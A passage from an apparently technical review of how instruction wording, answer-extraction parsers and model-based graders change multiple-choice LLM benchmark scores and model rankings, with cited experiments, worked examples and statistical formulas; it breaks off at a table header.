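When regular expressions extract the answers, the instruction seems to make no difference on average. Individual models do change, however. Phi-4-mini gained 4.8 points when asked to reason, while Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-2-7B each lost 5.4. When xFinder extracts the answers instead, nearly all of those losses disappear. The two Llama models had reached the right answer about as often as they did without the request for reasoning, but had written it in a form that the regular expressions missed.

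Molfese and colleagues describe a fundamental trade-off between easy extraction and free reasoning, but their results suggest that it is weaker for the better models. The step-by-step prompt also prescribed the form of the final answer, and the four highest-scoring models mostly complied. They lost a point or less when answers were extracted with regular expressions instead of xFinder, and they kept nearly all the benefit of reasoning. The three models that lost several points this way also gained the least from reasoning. Few-shot prompts avoided most of the trade-off on MMLU-Redux, averaging 60.3% with regular expressions and 60.7% with xFinder.

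Leaving the answer format completely open lowered the measured score even for a good model. On OpenBookQA, with regular expressions extracting the answers, Qwen2.5-7B scored 77.0% with the free prompt and 87.2% when the prompt prescribed a format. With xFinder extracting the answers, the same change raised the score by only 2.2 points, from 85.2% to 87.4%. Most of the ten-point gain therefore came from making the answers easier for the regular expressions to extract.

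Reasoning helped more on some subjects than on others. When xFinder extracted the answers, the free prompt beat the constrained one by 1.7 points across MMLU-Redux and by 2.5 points on its science and mathematics questions. The two prompts gave similar results on the humanities questions. On ARC, all eight models scored higher with step-by-step prompts than with constrained ones, by 3.2 points on average. The average gain on OpenBookQA was 1.4 points. These gains may be slightly off, because xFinder sometimes assigns an option to a reply in which the annotators found no valid answer, and step-by-step prompts produce more such replies.

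Molfese and colleagues expected larger models to follow similar trends, but tested none above 8 billion parameters. *LEVANTE-bench* (2026) found a more severe version of the same problem in small models that process images as well as text. For models under 2 billion parameters, instructions to reason step by step lowered accuracy by 23.5 points on a vocabulary task and 7.6 points on visual puzzles. The models used up their token budget before producing a readable answer.

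### Politeness and a format line, 100 times over

A single reply per question can't show whether an instruction makes a model more accurate or only more consistent. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting Science Report 1*, asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini each of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions 100 times per prompt. Both are 2024 models that don't reason before they reply. Their answers varied even though the temperature was zero.

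The standard prompt asked for the correct answer and ended with a line telling the model to begin its reply "The correct answer is". One variant dropped this format line. Two others opened with "Please answer the following question" or "I order you to answer the following question". Meincke and colleagues counted how many questions each model passed by three standards: a right answer in all 100 trials, in at least 90, or in at least 51. The format line changed the share of questions passed by these amounts:

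| Right answers needed, of 100 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | +8.6 points | +12.1 points |
| 90 | +5.6 points | +10.1 points |
| 51 | +1.5 points | −1.5 points |

The differences in the bottom row are well within chance, and GPT-4o's gain at the 90 standard is borderline. The format line made the models more consistent, but there is no sign that it increased the number of questions they answered correctly most of the time.

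Either effect of an instruction could explain this. Without the format line, the models may have written longer replies, which can vary more between runs. Or the parser may have missed a few replies. If it missed 2% at random, a question that the model always answers correctly would have only a $0.98^{100}$, or about 13%, chance of passing the strictest standard. The question would still pass the majority standard almost every time, and an ordinary accuracy score would fall by at most two points. Meincke and colleagues didn't separate the two explanations.

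Politeness had large effects on individual questions. Switching between "Please" and "I order you" changed GPT-4o's success rate by 61 percentage points on one question and by 63 points in the opposite direction on another. Over the whole test, most of these differences cancelled out. The exception was GPT-4o-mini at the majority standard, where its pass rate was 6.6 points higher with "Please". GPT-4o's pass rate was 4.0 points lower with "Please", though that could be chance. By the same standard, GPT-4o led GPT-4o-mini by about 12 points when the models were ordered to answer and by less than 3 when they were asked politely. With 198 questions, these gaps are uncertain, but they show how a neutral-looking phrase could favour one model.

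Meincke and colleagues conclude that format constraints also help in some cases and hurt in others. They give question-by-question figures only for politeness, so it is unclear how much the effect of format constraints varies.

### Asked to think, told not to explain

The differences were far larger in a more recent experiment, partly because its original instruction contradicted itself. Manik and Wang (2026), in *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models*, tested open models on ARC's Challenge set. Their prompt included "Let's think step by step" but then required only one capital letter and no explanation. They also wrote a second set of rules that allowed up to four short steps and required a last line with four hash signs and the letter. They ran both versions on 500 questions, with and without solved examples, and averaged the results over Gemma-4-26B-A4B,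 Gemma-4-E4B, Qwen3-8B and Phi-4-Reasoning.

| Rules in the prompt | Solved examples | Accuracy, strict parser | Accuracy, alternative parser | No answer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter only | No | 57.9% | 72.9% | 3.3% |
| Short reasoning, marked last line | No | 89.3% | 92.0% | 7.4% |
| Letter only | Yes | 63.8% | 69.6% | 0.6% |
| Short reasoning, marked last line | Yes | 82.3% | 85.8% | 9.9% |

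When the prompt contained no solved examples, the new rules raised accuracy by 31 points with the strict parser and by 19 with the alternative one. At least part of the gain therefore came from answers that were easier to parse. The rules both allowed reasoning and specified where the final answer should go, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

The average also obscures large differences between the models. In a separate run on 238 ARC questions with the contradictory prompt, the two Gemma models both scored 89.1%, while Qwen3-8B scored 34.0% and Phi-4-Reasoning 29.4%. If their scores on the 500 questions were similar to these, most of the gain must have come from Qwen3-8B and Phi-4-Reasoning. Even if both Gemma models had scored 100%, the other two would have had to average about 79% for the mean to reach 89.3%.

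Phi-4-Reasoning had usually found the right answer. When Manik and Wang searched its 238 replies more leniently, ignoring the reasoning traces, they recovered the correct option in 81.9% of them. The model tends to write a long trace regardless of the instructions, and the main ARC runs allowed only 256 tokens per reply. Under the letter-only rule it still reasoned, and the strict parser often recorded the wrong letter.

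The solved examples also contradicted the original rules. Each example showed some reasoning and ended with the marked line, but the rules that followed required a letter alone. The models copied the examples' ending in 36% of their replies.

### Models that reason by default

Many recent models are trained to produce a reasoning trace before the visible reply, whether or not the prompt asks for one. For these models, an instruction such as "Reply with the letter only" should restrict the visible reply but not the reasoning. If so, wording should matter less, as long as the evaluator gives the models enough tokens and separates the trace from the answer.

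The most direct test supports this. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, put 1,037 five-option questions from the US law school admission test to eight reasoning models under three prompts. The minimal prompt only asked for the answer. The structured prompt cast the model as an expert and prescribed a method for eliminating options. The third told it to respond with only a letter. Five of the eight models show the range of results:

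| Model | Minimal | Structured | Letter only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.8% | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 97.9% | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 93.2% | 93.3% | 93.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B | 63.2% | 61.7% | 62.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B | 56.7% | 57.9% | 56.6% |

None of the eight models' scores differed significantly across the prompts. For GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, Ku also showed that every difference was smaller than two points. A model that gets 98% right has little room to improve, so those two results are weaker evidence than they look. The two small distilled models had plenty of room to improve, and their scores still changed by no more than 1.5 points, though their answers were too variable for Ku to rule out differences of two points or more.

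Ku's results also show that a small test can mislead. On a newer exam with only 77 questions, DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B scored 53.2% with the minimal prompt and 70.1% with the letter-only prompt, but this 17-point gap disappeared on the larger set.

Turning off the reasoning phase lowered accuracy on the 1,037 questions by 3.4 points for GPT-5 and 2.5 points for Claude Opus 4. Ku didn't report separate results for each of the three prompts with reasoning off, so the experiment doesn't establish that the reasoning phase made these models insensitive to wording.

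That may not be the whole explanation. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) asked ten models for replies in JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX, all much more demanding than a single letter. They looked for the answer even in replies that broke the format, so their scores mostly reflect how well the models worked out the answer. With reasoning off, requesting a format lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy on GPQA Diamond by 3.7 to 7.4 points, from 52.0%. Claude Haiku 4.5, also with reasoning off, started at 60.1% and lost nothing under any of the four formats. Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4-nano also showed little or no loss on average across the three reasoning benchmarks. Some recent models can evidently handle a format request without a separate reasoning phase.

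Reasoning did help the open models. Lee and colleagues report that they recovered most of the lost accuracy by turning it on, or by letting the model answer freely and reformat its reply in a second step. But the evidence for a loss on multiple-choice questions is mixed. Across the six open models, only 7 of 48 comparisons on GPQA were statistically significant, compared with 28 of 48 on ZebraLogic, a set of multiple-choice logic puzzles. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) cites a causal analysis that found no effect of output format in 43 of 48 scenarios. The paper itself finds that the same prompting technique can be harmless for a strong model and severely harmful for a weaker one.

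Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons*, directly examined the gap between two models. They gave six open models questions about molecules, graphs, music, tables and mathematics, and worded the instruction in five ways. The molecule, graph and music questions each had four options. In one condition, the model reasoned in writing, then the software added the text "ANSWER:" and read the answer there, using letter scoring for the multiple-choice questions. This avoids much of the trade-off between reasoning and extraction, because the model can write its reasoning in any format and the answer still appears in a known place, but it requires access to the model's probabilities.

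Reasoning raised the average accuracy of all six models on graphs, for instance from 73% to 90% for Qwen3-8B. It did not significantly widen the range of the accuracy gap between any two models across wordings. No pair reversed, which Modrzejewski and Radzikowski define as one model leading by more than five points under one wording and trailing by more than five under another. Their result covers only reasoning that a model writes on request, because they turned off Qwen3-8B's built-in reasoning and left that mode to future work.

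Two experiments from 2025 also found that changing an instruction had little effect on reasoning models, but neither measured how rewording affects multiple-choice accuracy. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation is All You Need*, moved an instruction from after the question to before it on the AIME mathematics competition, where the answers are numbers. The scores of four distilled DeepSeek-R1 models changed by less than two points, and repeating a test could change a score by up to 1.4 points. *ReasonIF* (2025) compared two wordings of an instruction about the reasoning trace and found no significant difference in how well models obeyed it.

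None of these experiments measures how much wording matters for the leading commercial models of late 2026. Ku tested 2025 models with only three prompts, on an exam that the best models had nearly mastered. The main missing experiment is a test of current reasoning models on hard multiple-choice questions, with many wordings and with reasoning both on and off.

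## How a parser turns generated text into a score

A parser is usually a list of rules that the harness tries in order. The first rule looks for the exact form that the instruction requested. If it finds nothing, the harness tries looser rules. If those fail, the harness marks the reply wrong or guesses.

Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026), in *INCLUDE-2.0*, describe a parser of this kind. Their benchmark has more than 220,000 four-option questions in 91 languages, mostly from school, university and licensing exams. The instruction allows any amount of reasoning but requires the model to put its letter between two answer tags, which are short markers that open and close the answer. The parser then works through these rules:

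1. Take the letter between the tags, if nothing else stands there.
2. Take the first letter from A to D between the tags, even if other text follows it.
3. Take the reply itself, if it is a single letter.
4. Take a letter at the start of the reply, if punctuation and text follow it.
5. Take the letter after a phrase such as "the answer is".
6. Otherwise record no answer, which scores zero.

Romanou and colleagues started with only rule 1. They added the fallbacks after seeing which answer formats the models used, and they now calculate both a strict and a lenient score. Their template may contribute to failures under the strict rule, because it specifies tags but ends with the cue "Answer:", which can lead a model to write just a letter. A correct answer written only as "B" scores zero under the strict rule but gets full credit under the lenient ones.

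Looser rules recover answers like that one, but they can also misread a reply. Suppose a model answers the question about air with "A. Oxygen is a tempting choice. If the question asked for a noble gas, the answer is D. But air is about 78% nitrogen." It then writes "B. Nitrogen" between the tags. Each rule, applied on its own, treats this reply differently:

| Rule | What it returns | Result |
|---|---|---|
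| 1. Letter alone between the tags | Nothing, because a word follows the letter | Wrong |
| 2. First letter between the tags | B | Right |
| 3. Reply is a single letter | Nothing | Wrong |
| 4. Letter at the start of the reply | A | Wrong |
| 5. Letter after "the answer is" | D | Wrong |
| Random guess | Any of the four | Right one time in four |

The full parser gets this reply right because it tries rule 2 before the rules that would return A or D. If the model had left out the tags and ended with "so I choose nitrogen", rule 4 would have returned A. The strict and lenient parsers would both score the reply zero, but the strict one would record a failure, while the lenient one would record a choice of oxygen, making the evaluator less likely to notice the problem.

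The instruction can supply text that the parser mistakes for an answer. Romanou and colleagues print "A/B/C/D" between the tags to show the format. If a weak model copies this line, its output fails rule 1, but rule 2 takes the first letter and returns A, which would earn a point on about a quarter of questions.

Harnesses also differ in what they do when none of their rules finds an answer. According to *ABCD* (Nowak, Cadet and Chin, 2026), standard protocols for multiple-choice benchmarks then pick an option at random. The paper's own method compares the text of the answer with the options. When its rules fail, it uses the last sentence of the reply, because that sentence may still agree with the model's reasoning. A random pick has an expected score of $1/k$ on a question with $k$ options, so a model that never writes a readable answer would score about 25% on a four-option test and 10%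 on a ten-option one.

### The share of replies that the parser reads

Suppose a harness collects $N$ replies, its parser extracts an option from $R$ of them, and $C$ of those options are correct. If failures count as wrong, the score is

$$S = \frac{C}{N} = \frac{R}{N} \times \frac{C}{R}$$

The first factor is the readable share, and the second is the accuracy on readable replies. The earlier formula, $S = a \cdot r$, split the same score differently. It started from the replies that contain the right answer, which only a careful reader can count. A harness can count $N$, $R$ and $C$ automatically, so an evaluator can report both factors with no extra work.

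Take two invented models on a four-option test. Model A is right on 80% of its readable replies and model B on 75%, but A's replies are harder to read:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Readable share | 90% | 99% |
| Accuracy on readable replies | 80% | 75% |
| Score if failures count as wrong | 72.0% | 74.3% |
| Score if the harness guesses on failures | 74.5% | 74.5% |
| Score if the harness leaves failures out | 80.0% | 75.0% |

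B leads under the first policy, the models tie under the second, and A leads under the third. Nothing about the replies has changed.

Now suppose a clearer instruction makes 99% of A's replies readable and leaves B's unchanged. If unreadable replies count as wrong, A scores 0.99 × 80%, or 79.2%, and B still scores 74.3%, so A overtakes B even though it is no better at answering the questions.

This calculation assumes that A's accuracy on readable replies stays at 80% as more replies become readable. That may not hold, because a model is more likely to run out of tokens, or to end without choosing, on a question it finds hard. In the example, nine more of A's replies in every hundred become readable, and A needs 2.25 of those nine, or a quarter, to be correct to match B. So A takes the lead if it does any better than chance on them, even if its accuracy there is far below 80%.

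A clearer instruction may also affect the other ninety replies. If it shortened A's reasoning and lowered A's accuracy on readable replies from 80% to 75%, the two models would tie again.

The share of replies that the parser can read can also change when the instruction stays the same. Verma ran Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems with numerical answers, and varied only the maximum length of a reply. With a limit of 256 tokens, 59.2% of the replies reached the limit and accuracy was 51.6%. With 1,024 tokens, 0.2% reached it and accuracy was 93.2%. An instruction that asks for longer working could lower accuracy in a similar way under a fixed limit. Some replies that reached the limit were still readable. At 256 tokens, 40.8% of the replies finished, so at least a tenth of all replies were marked correct without finishing.

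### Three parsers on the same text

To isolate the parser, Verma had Qwen3-8B answer the 1,319 problems in the GSM8K test set once, with a limit of 512 tokens, and saved the replies. Three parsers then scored exactly the same text:

| Rule | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Last number in the reply | 1,192 | 90.4% |
| Number after four hash signs | 1,159 | 87.9% |
| Number after "answer is", "final answer" or a closing equals sign, otherwise the last number | 720 | 54.6% |

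The strict rule missed some answers because the final number wasn't next to the hash signs. The rule that looked loosest did far worse because its patterns also matched intermediate steps. It probably extracted a number from almost every reply, since it falls back on the last number in the reply. If so, its readable share was close to 100%, and nearly all of its loss came from lower accuracy on readable replies.

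This problem is milder for multiple-choice parsers, because option letters appear mostly when the model discusses an option, whereas arithmetic fills a reply with numbers. But a model that goes through the options one by one before choosing still produces several candidate letters, as in the oxygen example. Verma tested only one model in this experiment, so it shows how much a parser can change a score but not whether it would change a ranking.

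### Failures that the parser doesn't report

In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) tested 36 open models with 135 million to 70 billion parameters. Six of their 15 benchmarks were multiple choice, including MMLU, GPQA and ARC. Every prompt told the model to end with "Final answer:" and its answer. The harness used a regular expression to extract the answer from that line, then checked whether it exactly matched the correct option.

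For comparison, the language model Nemotron-Super-v1.5 received the question, the correct answer and the reply, and judged whether the reply was right. Eleven people made 3,212 annotations on a sample of its judgments and agreed with it 97.5% of the time. The table shows how far the regular-expression score differed from Nemotron's on the multiple-choice benchmarks. It separates replies the parser could not read from replies it read but failed to match correctly.

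| Model | Points from parse failures | Points from matching | Total difference | Average change in rank, of 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 3B | −8.5 | −4.6 | −13.1 | Down 0.5 |
| Llama-3 8B | −0.9 | −22.3 | −23.3 | Down 6.4 |
| Llama-3 70B | −1.1 | −0.1 | −1.1 | Up 1.3 |
| Gemma-3 4B | −0.2 | +0.5 | +0.3 | Up 6.2 |
| Qwen-3 4B | −0.5 | −2.7 | −3.2 | Up 3.5 |
| Qwen-3 14B | −0.7 | −18.6 | −19.3 | Down 13.2 |
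| Qwen-3 32B | −0.5 | −23.3 | −23.8 | Down 17.6 |

Qwen-3 32B lost almost 24 points and fell nearly 18 places, but parse failures accounted for only half a point of that loss. The parser found its "Final answer:" line but rejected what the line contained. For example, an extracted answer of "B. Nitrogen" fails an exact comparison with "B". Gemma-3 4B rose six places although its score hardly changed, because models that had been ahead of it lost points.

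An evaluator who checked only the parse-failure rate would have seen nothing wrong with Qwen-3 32B. The formula's readable share was close to 100%, and the error was in the accuracy on readable replies, where it looks like a lack of knowledge. Parse failures lowered Llama-3 3B's score far more than that of any other model in the table. At least 8.5% of its replies must have been unreadable on average, since each lost point comes from correct replies that the parser couldn't read.

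The failure rate also depends on the task. For the medium and large models, it was often close to zero on multiple-choice questions. On mathematics problems with free-form answers in the same experiment, the parser failed on more than 60% of Llama-3 70B's replies and about 20% of Qwen-3 32B's. Llama-3 70B had lost barely a point on multiple choice, so a model whose replies parse reliably on one benchmark can still have a high failure rate with a similar parser on another.

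Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues trained a small language model, with 210 million parameters, to grade replies. On multiple-choice questions, the regular expression agreed with Nemotron's judgments 88.8% of the time. Using the trained grader only where the regular expression found nothing raised agreement only slightly, to 90.5%. Using it for every reply raised agreement to 97.7%.

This comparison used one prompt, so it doesn't measure the effect of wording, but it shows how strongly one combination of instruction and parser can favour some models over others. A stricter instruction, such as one forbidding any text after the letter, might have removed many of the mismatches and moved Qwen-3 32B back near its proper rank.

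### A repaired parser and a stable ranking

A parser can fail on nearly all of a model's replies and still leave the ranking of models almost unchanged. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) introduces BenchHub, a collection of questions from 54 benchmarks, and tests 15 open models on its English and Korean parts. The instruction, written in the language of the question, asked for the final answer inside a box, which a model produces with a short piece of typesetting code. The parser failed on 13.3% of Gemma-3-4B's English replies and 98.0% of its Korean ones.

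The researchers then improved the fallback rules for Korean and rescored all the replies. Gemma-3-4B's failure rate fell from 98.0% to 1.1%, Olmo-3-7B's fell from 66.8% to 14.8%, and no model remained above 15%. The figures for Gemma-3-4B aren't entirely reliable, because according to another table in the paper, neither kind of rule could parse 43.4% of its Korean replies.

The paper compares the rankings before and after the repair with Spearman's rank correlation, another measure of agreement between two orders:

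$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_{i} d_i^2}{K(K^2-1)}$$

Here $K$ is the number of models and $d_i$ is the number of places that model $i$ moved. Like Kendall's tau, the coefficient is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. It was 0.99 between the rankings before and after the repair, and most of the difference from 1 came from Gemma-3-4B.

This is only limited reassurance, because the repair made a large difference to only a few models, and a correlation over 15 models barely changes when one model moves. If one model climbs two places and the two it passes each drop one, $\rho$ is still 0.99. Gemma-3-4B also has the lowest overall Korean accuracy reported in the paper, 19% on a random sample of questions, so even a large gain might not lift it past many others. If the same fault had affected a model in the middle of a group with similar scores, the repair could have moved it much further.

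The Korean ranking still differed from the English one after the repair, and the researchers reasonably conclude that extraction errors were not the main cause. But the two rankings come from different questions as well as different languages, so the remaining difference isn't evidence that instruction wording affects rankings.

The researchers also read 160 of the replies that the repaired parser still couldn't handle. Only two contained a valid answer. The others gave irrelevant explanations, repeated the options or never answered. An even better parser would gain almost nothing from such replies. The example with models A and B assumed 80% accuracy on newly readable replies, which is impossible if hardly any of them contain an answer. A clearer instruction might help by getting the model to choose.

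### Is the model sensitive, or the grader?

Studies of prompt sensitivity may have attributed to models score differences that came largely from how the answers were graded. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *Flaw or Artifact?*. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, each with 12 prompt templates that GPT-4o had paraphrased from the originals. They scored the results first by conventional methods and then by giving Gemini 2.0 Flash the question, the correct answer and the model's reply, and having it judge whether the reply was right.

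For the three multiple-choice benchmarks, the conventional method was likelihood scoring, which Hua and colleagues could apply only to the four open models: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Ministral-8B. The table gives the Spearman correlation between the model rankings under two templates, averaged over pairs of templates.

| Benchmark | Likelihood scoring, 4 open models | Graded replies, same 4 models | Graded replies, all 7 models |
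|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

The first two columns of figures give the fairer comparison, because the last includes three commercial models that all scored well above the open ones on ARC. Models that far apart seldom swap ranks, so including them raises the correlation regardless of the grader. Among the four open models, the ranking became very stable on ARC but only moderately stable on GPQA. With four models, swapping two adjacent ones gives a correlation of 0.8, so an average of 0.50 means that the ranking often changed by more than that.

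Under likelihood scoring, Gemma-2's accuracy on ARC ranged from 25% to 90% across the 12 templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When Gemini graded its written replies instead, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. The paper gives the range of the graded scores as 17 points, but that is impossible for 12 scores with a standard deviation of 0.5. A range of 1.7 points would be consistent with it.

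These results support a narrower conclusion than the one Hua and colleagues draw. An accuracy of 25% is what guessing gives, so under at least one template a scoring fault seems to have left Gemma-2's option probabilities with no information about the question, much as happened when Verma read the letter at the wrong position in a chat template. But on multiple choice, the model wrote nothing in one condition and an answer in the other, so the change of grader came with a change in what the model did. The templates also varied the option labels, which had an effect separate from the wording. Hua and colleagues report that switching from letters to numbers completely reversed the order of the four open models on ARC.

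Their results on mathematics suggest that a language model isn't needed for stable scores. On MATH, a set of competition problems, they used a rule-based checker that simplifies expressions and tests whether two are equivalent. The average correlation between rankings under different templates was 0.959 when this checker graded the answers and 0.965 when Gemini did.

Hua and colleagues also had people judge replies directly, which gives the best evidence on whether the model itself changes its answers. For each multiple-choice benchmark, they collected Gemma-2's replies to 50 questions under all 12 templates. The model was consistently right or consistently wrong on 86% of the ARC questions, 80% of the OpenBookQA questions and 52% of the GPQA questions. On GPQA, then, its answers to nearly half of the questions switched between right and wrong at least once, although Hua and colleagues present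 all three figures as high rates of agreement. Gemma-2 always took the most probable next token, so random sampling can't explain the changes. The model's answers to hard questions therefore depend on the template, even when people do the marking.

Molfese and colleagues applied both regular expressions and xFinder to the same replies, which allows a more direct comparison. On MMLU-Redux, the eight models' gains and losses from the step-by-step instruction spanned about ten points with regular expressions and about five with xFinder. The parser therefore accounted for roughly half of this spread, and the other half probably reflects differences in how much each model gained from reasoning.

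### What a model-based grader gets wrong

A language model that grades replies makes errors of its own, and they needn't fall equally on every model. Suppose a grader rejects a share $\beta$ of right answers and accepts a share $\alpha$ of wrong ones. A model with a true accuracy of $p$ then appears to score

$$\hat{p} = p(1-\beta) + (1-p)\alpha$$

If neither error rate changes with the instruction, a true change of $\Delta p$ appears as $(1-\alpha-\beta)\Delta p$. With both error rates at 5%, a ten-point effect of wording appears as nine points. A grader that accepts every reply would show no prompt sensitivity. Low variance therefore doesn't show that a grader is accurate. But grader error can't explain the collapse in Gemma-2's variance, because Hua and colleagues found that Gemini's verdicts closely matched human verdicts.

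The more serious problem is unequal error. If the grader is harsher on one model's style, or on the replies that one instruction produces, it will create differences that aren't there. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues measured how often several graders agreed with Nemotron's judgments:

| Grader | MMLU | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Regular expression | 88.1% | 68.0% |
| Qwen-3 14B | 98.6% | 95.3% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 98.3% | 92.5% |
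| Their trained grader, 210 million parameters | 98.5% | 93.5% |
| JudgeLM 33B | 66.6% | 73.5% |
| Qwen-3 0.6B | 50.2% | 65.9% |

The good graders are far better than the regular expression, but on GPQA they still disagree with the reference on 5% to 8% of replies, which is more than the gap between many neighbouring models on a leaderboard. JudgeLM did worse than the regular expression on MMLU, even though it was trained for grading. The reference judgments come from another language model, Nemotron, so the table doesn't show any mistakes that Nemotron shares with a grader.

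The trained grader's accuracy also varied with the model being graded. It agreed with Nemotron on 98.6% of EuroLLM-9B's multiple-choice replies but on only 93.4% of EuroLLM-1.7B's. These figures don't show whether the grader's mistakes raised or lowered the smaller model's score, but they could shift it by several points more than the larger model's.

Hua and colleagues checked for this kind of problem by having GPT-4o-mini grade the ARC replies as well. The two graders gave nearly the same average for most models, and a similar spread across templates for six of the seven. The exception was Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose accuracy had a standard deviation across templates of 2.0 points when it graded its own replies and 0.5 points when GPT-4o-mini graded them. This fourfold difference in measured prompt sensitivity came from the choice of grader, and is the same kind of artefact that the paper attributes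 to older methods. The choice of grader also changed GPT-4.1-mini's lead over Gemini, which was 1.1 points with Gemini as the grader and 0.3 points with GPT-4o-mini.

### Whether format should count

Researchers disagree about what the score should measure, so even a perfect grader wouldn't settle the dispute. Romanou and colleagues accept that their method may mix knowledge with the ability to follow a precise instruction, but they argue that a modern model needs that ability to be useful. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* counts failures as wrong on similar grounds, because following an instruction in Korean is partly a test of Korean. Gemma-3-4B's failure rate was seven times as high in Korean as in English, although the instruction asked for the same box.

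Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues agree that following a format is an important ability, but they argue that it should not affect a measurement of knowledge or reasoning. Their results offer some support for this view. Qwen-3 32B lost 24 points even though it almost always wrote the line the prompt asked for, so its low score did not measure a failure to follow instructions in any useful sense.

The right choice depends on how the score will be used. A company that feeds a model's replies straight into other software will lose every reply the software can't read, so it can use a strict score to predict performance, provided that the test uses the same format. Someone who wants to know how much chemistry a model has learned would do better with a lenient parser or a tested grader. Publishing the share of replies the parser could read next to the score helps both. In the example above, readers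 would see that A is right more often than B when the parser can read the reply, and that B's replies are readable more often, which a single score of 72.0% or 74.3% doesn't show.

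## When unequal shifts in accuracy change the ranking

A new instruction can change a model's score by ten points and leave its rank alone, because the other models' scores may change by ten points too. Only the differences between those changes affect the order. To separate the two, write the accuracy of model $m$ under instruction $i$ as

$$S_{mi} = \mu + \alpha_m + \beta_i + \gamma_{mi}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average accuracy across all models and instructions. The model effect $\alpha_m$ is how far model $m$'s average accuracy lies above or below $\mu$. The wording effect $\beta_i$ is how much instruction $i$ raises or lowers accuracy, averaged over all models. The interaction $\gamma_{mi}$ is the remaining gain or loss specific to model $m$ under instruction $i$.

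Now compare two models, P and Q, under the same instruction:

$$S_{Pi} - S_{Qi} = (\alpha_P - \alpha_Q) + (\gamma_{Pi} - \gamma_{Qi})$$

The wording effect common to both models cancels when we subtract one model's accuracy from the other's. If P is the better model on average, Q can overtake it under instruction $i$ only if the interaction between model and instruction favours Q by more than P's average lead, $\alpha_P - \alpha_Q$.

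Take two invented models and two instructions:

| | Instruction 1 | Instruction 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 80% | 74% | 77% |
| Model Q | 77% | 75% | 76% |
| Average | 78.5% | 74.5% | 76.5% |

On average, P leads Q by one point. The wording effects are +2 points for instruction 1 and −2 for instruction 2, and they apply equally to both models, so they don't change the lead. P's interaction is +1 under instruction 1 and −1 under instruction 2, and Q's is the reverse. The interactions therefore add two points to P's lead under instruction 1, making it three, and subtract two under instruction 2, which puts Q ahead by one.

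A change in wording can affect two models' accuracy very differently without reversing their ranking. In the politeness experiment by Meincke and colleagues, GPT-4o's lead over GPT-4o-mini shrank sharply, but GPT-4o stayed ahead. Small edits may affect models almost equally. The two small edits that Alzahrani and colleagues tested under letter scoring reversed the order of at most two of 55 model pairs.

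The formula isolates the effect of wording only if nothing else changes with it. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026), which splits the variance of scores in a similar way, requires prompt variants to share the same answer format, reasoning level and scoring mode. Few experiments on rankings meet that condition.

### The same example on 1,000 questions

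A benchmark's questions are a sample of the questions its makers could have asked, and another sample would have given slightly different scores. For two models that answer the same questions, the size of this sampling error depends on the questions that only one of them gets right. If P alone is right on $b$ questions and Q alone on $c$, P leads by $b - c$ questions, and the standard error of that lead is

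$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{N}} \approx \sqrt{b + c}$$

Suppose the test has 1,000 questions, and under each instruction exactly one of the models is right on 150 of them:

| | Only P right | Only Q right | P's lead, in questions | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction 1 | 90 | 60 | +30 | +6 to +54 |
| Instruction 2 | 70 | 80 | −10 | −34 to +14 |

P's lead under instruction 1 is probably real. Q's lead under instruction 2 is smaller than one standard error, so the two models may well be equally accurate under that instruction, or P may still be slightly better.

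The lead changed by 40 questions between the two instructions. If the errors in the two leads were independent, the standard error of that change would be about 17 questions. The actual standard error is probably smaller, because many of the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong will be the same under both instructions. There is fair evidence that the instruction changed the gap, but no good evidence that it changed which model is better.

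With 10,000 questions and the same proportions, the standard error would fall from 1.2 points to 0.4, and Q's one-point lead under instruction 2 would be convincing. The interaction would stay the same size because it comes from the instruction. The standard error reported with a benchmark score usually accounts only for the choice of questions, so a very large test can give a precise ranking that holds for one wording but not another.

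### Hundreds of wordings for one task

*State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct test of instruction wording, though it is now a few model generations old. It tested 20 models on 39 tasks. Sixteen were open models with 80 million to 15 billion parameters, such as Flan-T5, Alpaca and Vicuna. The other four were OpenAI models, which it tested on a smaller scale.

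They had GPT-3.5-Turbo rewrite the original instruction for each of 25 tasks, and a team member removed the versions that no longer fitted the task. Ten of these tasks were simple word puzzles from LMENTRY, and 15 were classification and multiple-choice tasks from BIG-bench Hard. For another 14 tasks, from BIG-bench Lite, they used instructions that people had written.

To measure how well the instructions agreed on the order of the models, they used Kendall's W. If $m$ instructions each rank $n$ models, and $R_k$ is the sum of the ranks that model $k$ receives, then

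$$W = \frac{12\sum_{k=1}^{n}(R_k - \bar{R})^2}{m^2(n^3 - n)}$$

where $\bar{R}$ is the average of those sums. W is 1 if every instruction ranks the models in the same order and close to 0 if the rankings have nothing in common. Without ties, the average Spearman correlation between two of the instructions is $(mW - 1)/(m - 1)$, which is nearly the same as W when there are many instructions.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Instructions per task | Kendall's W |
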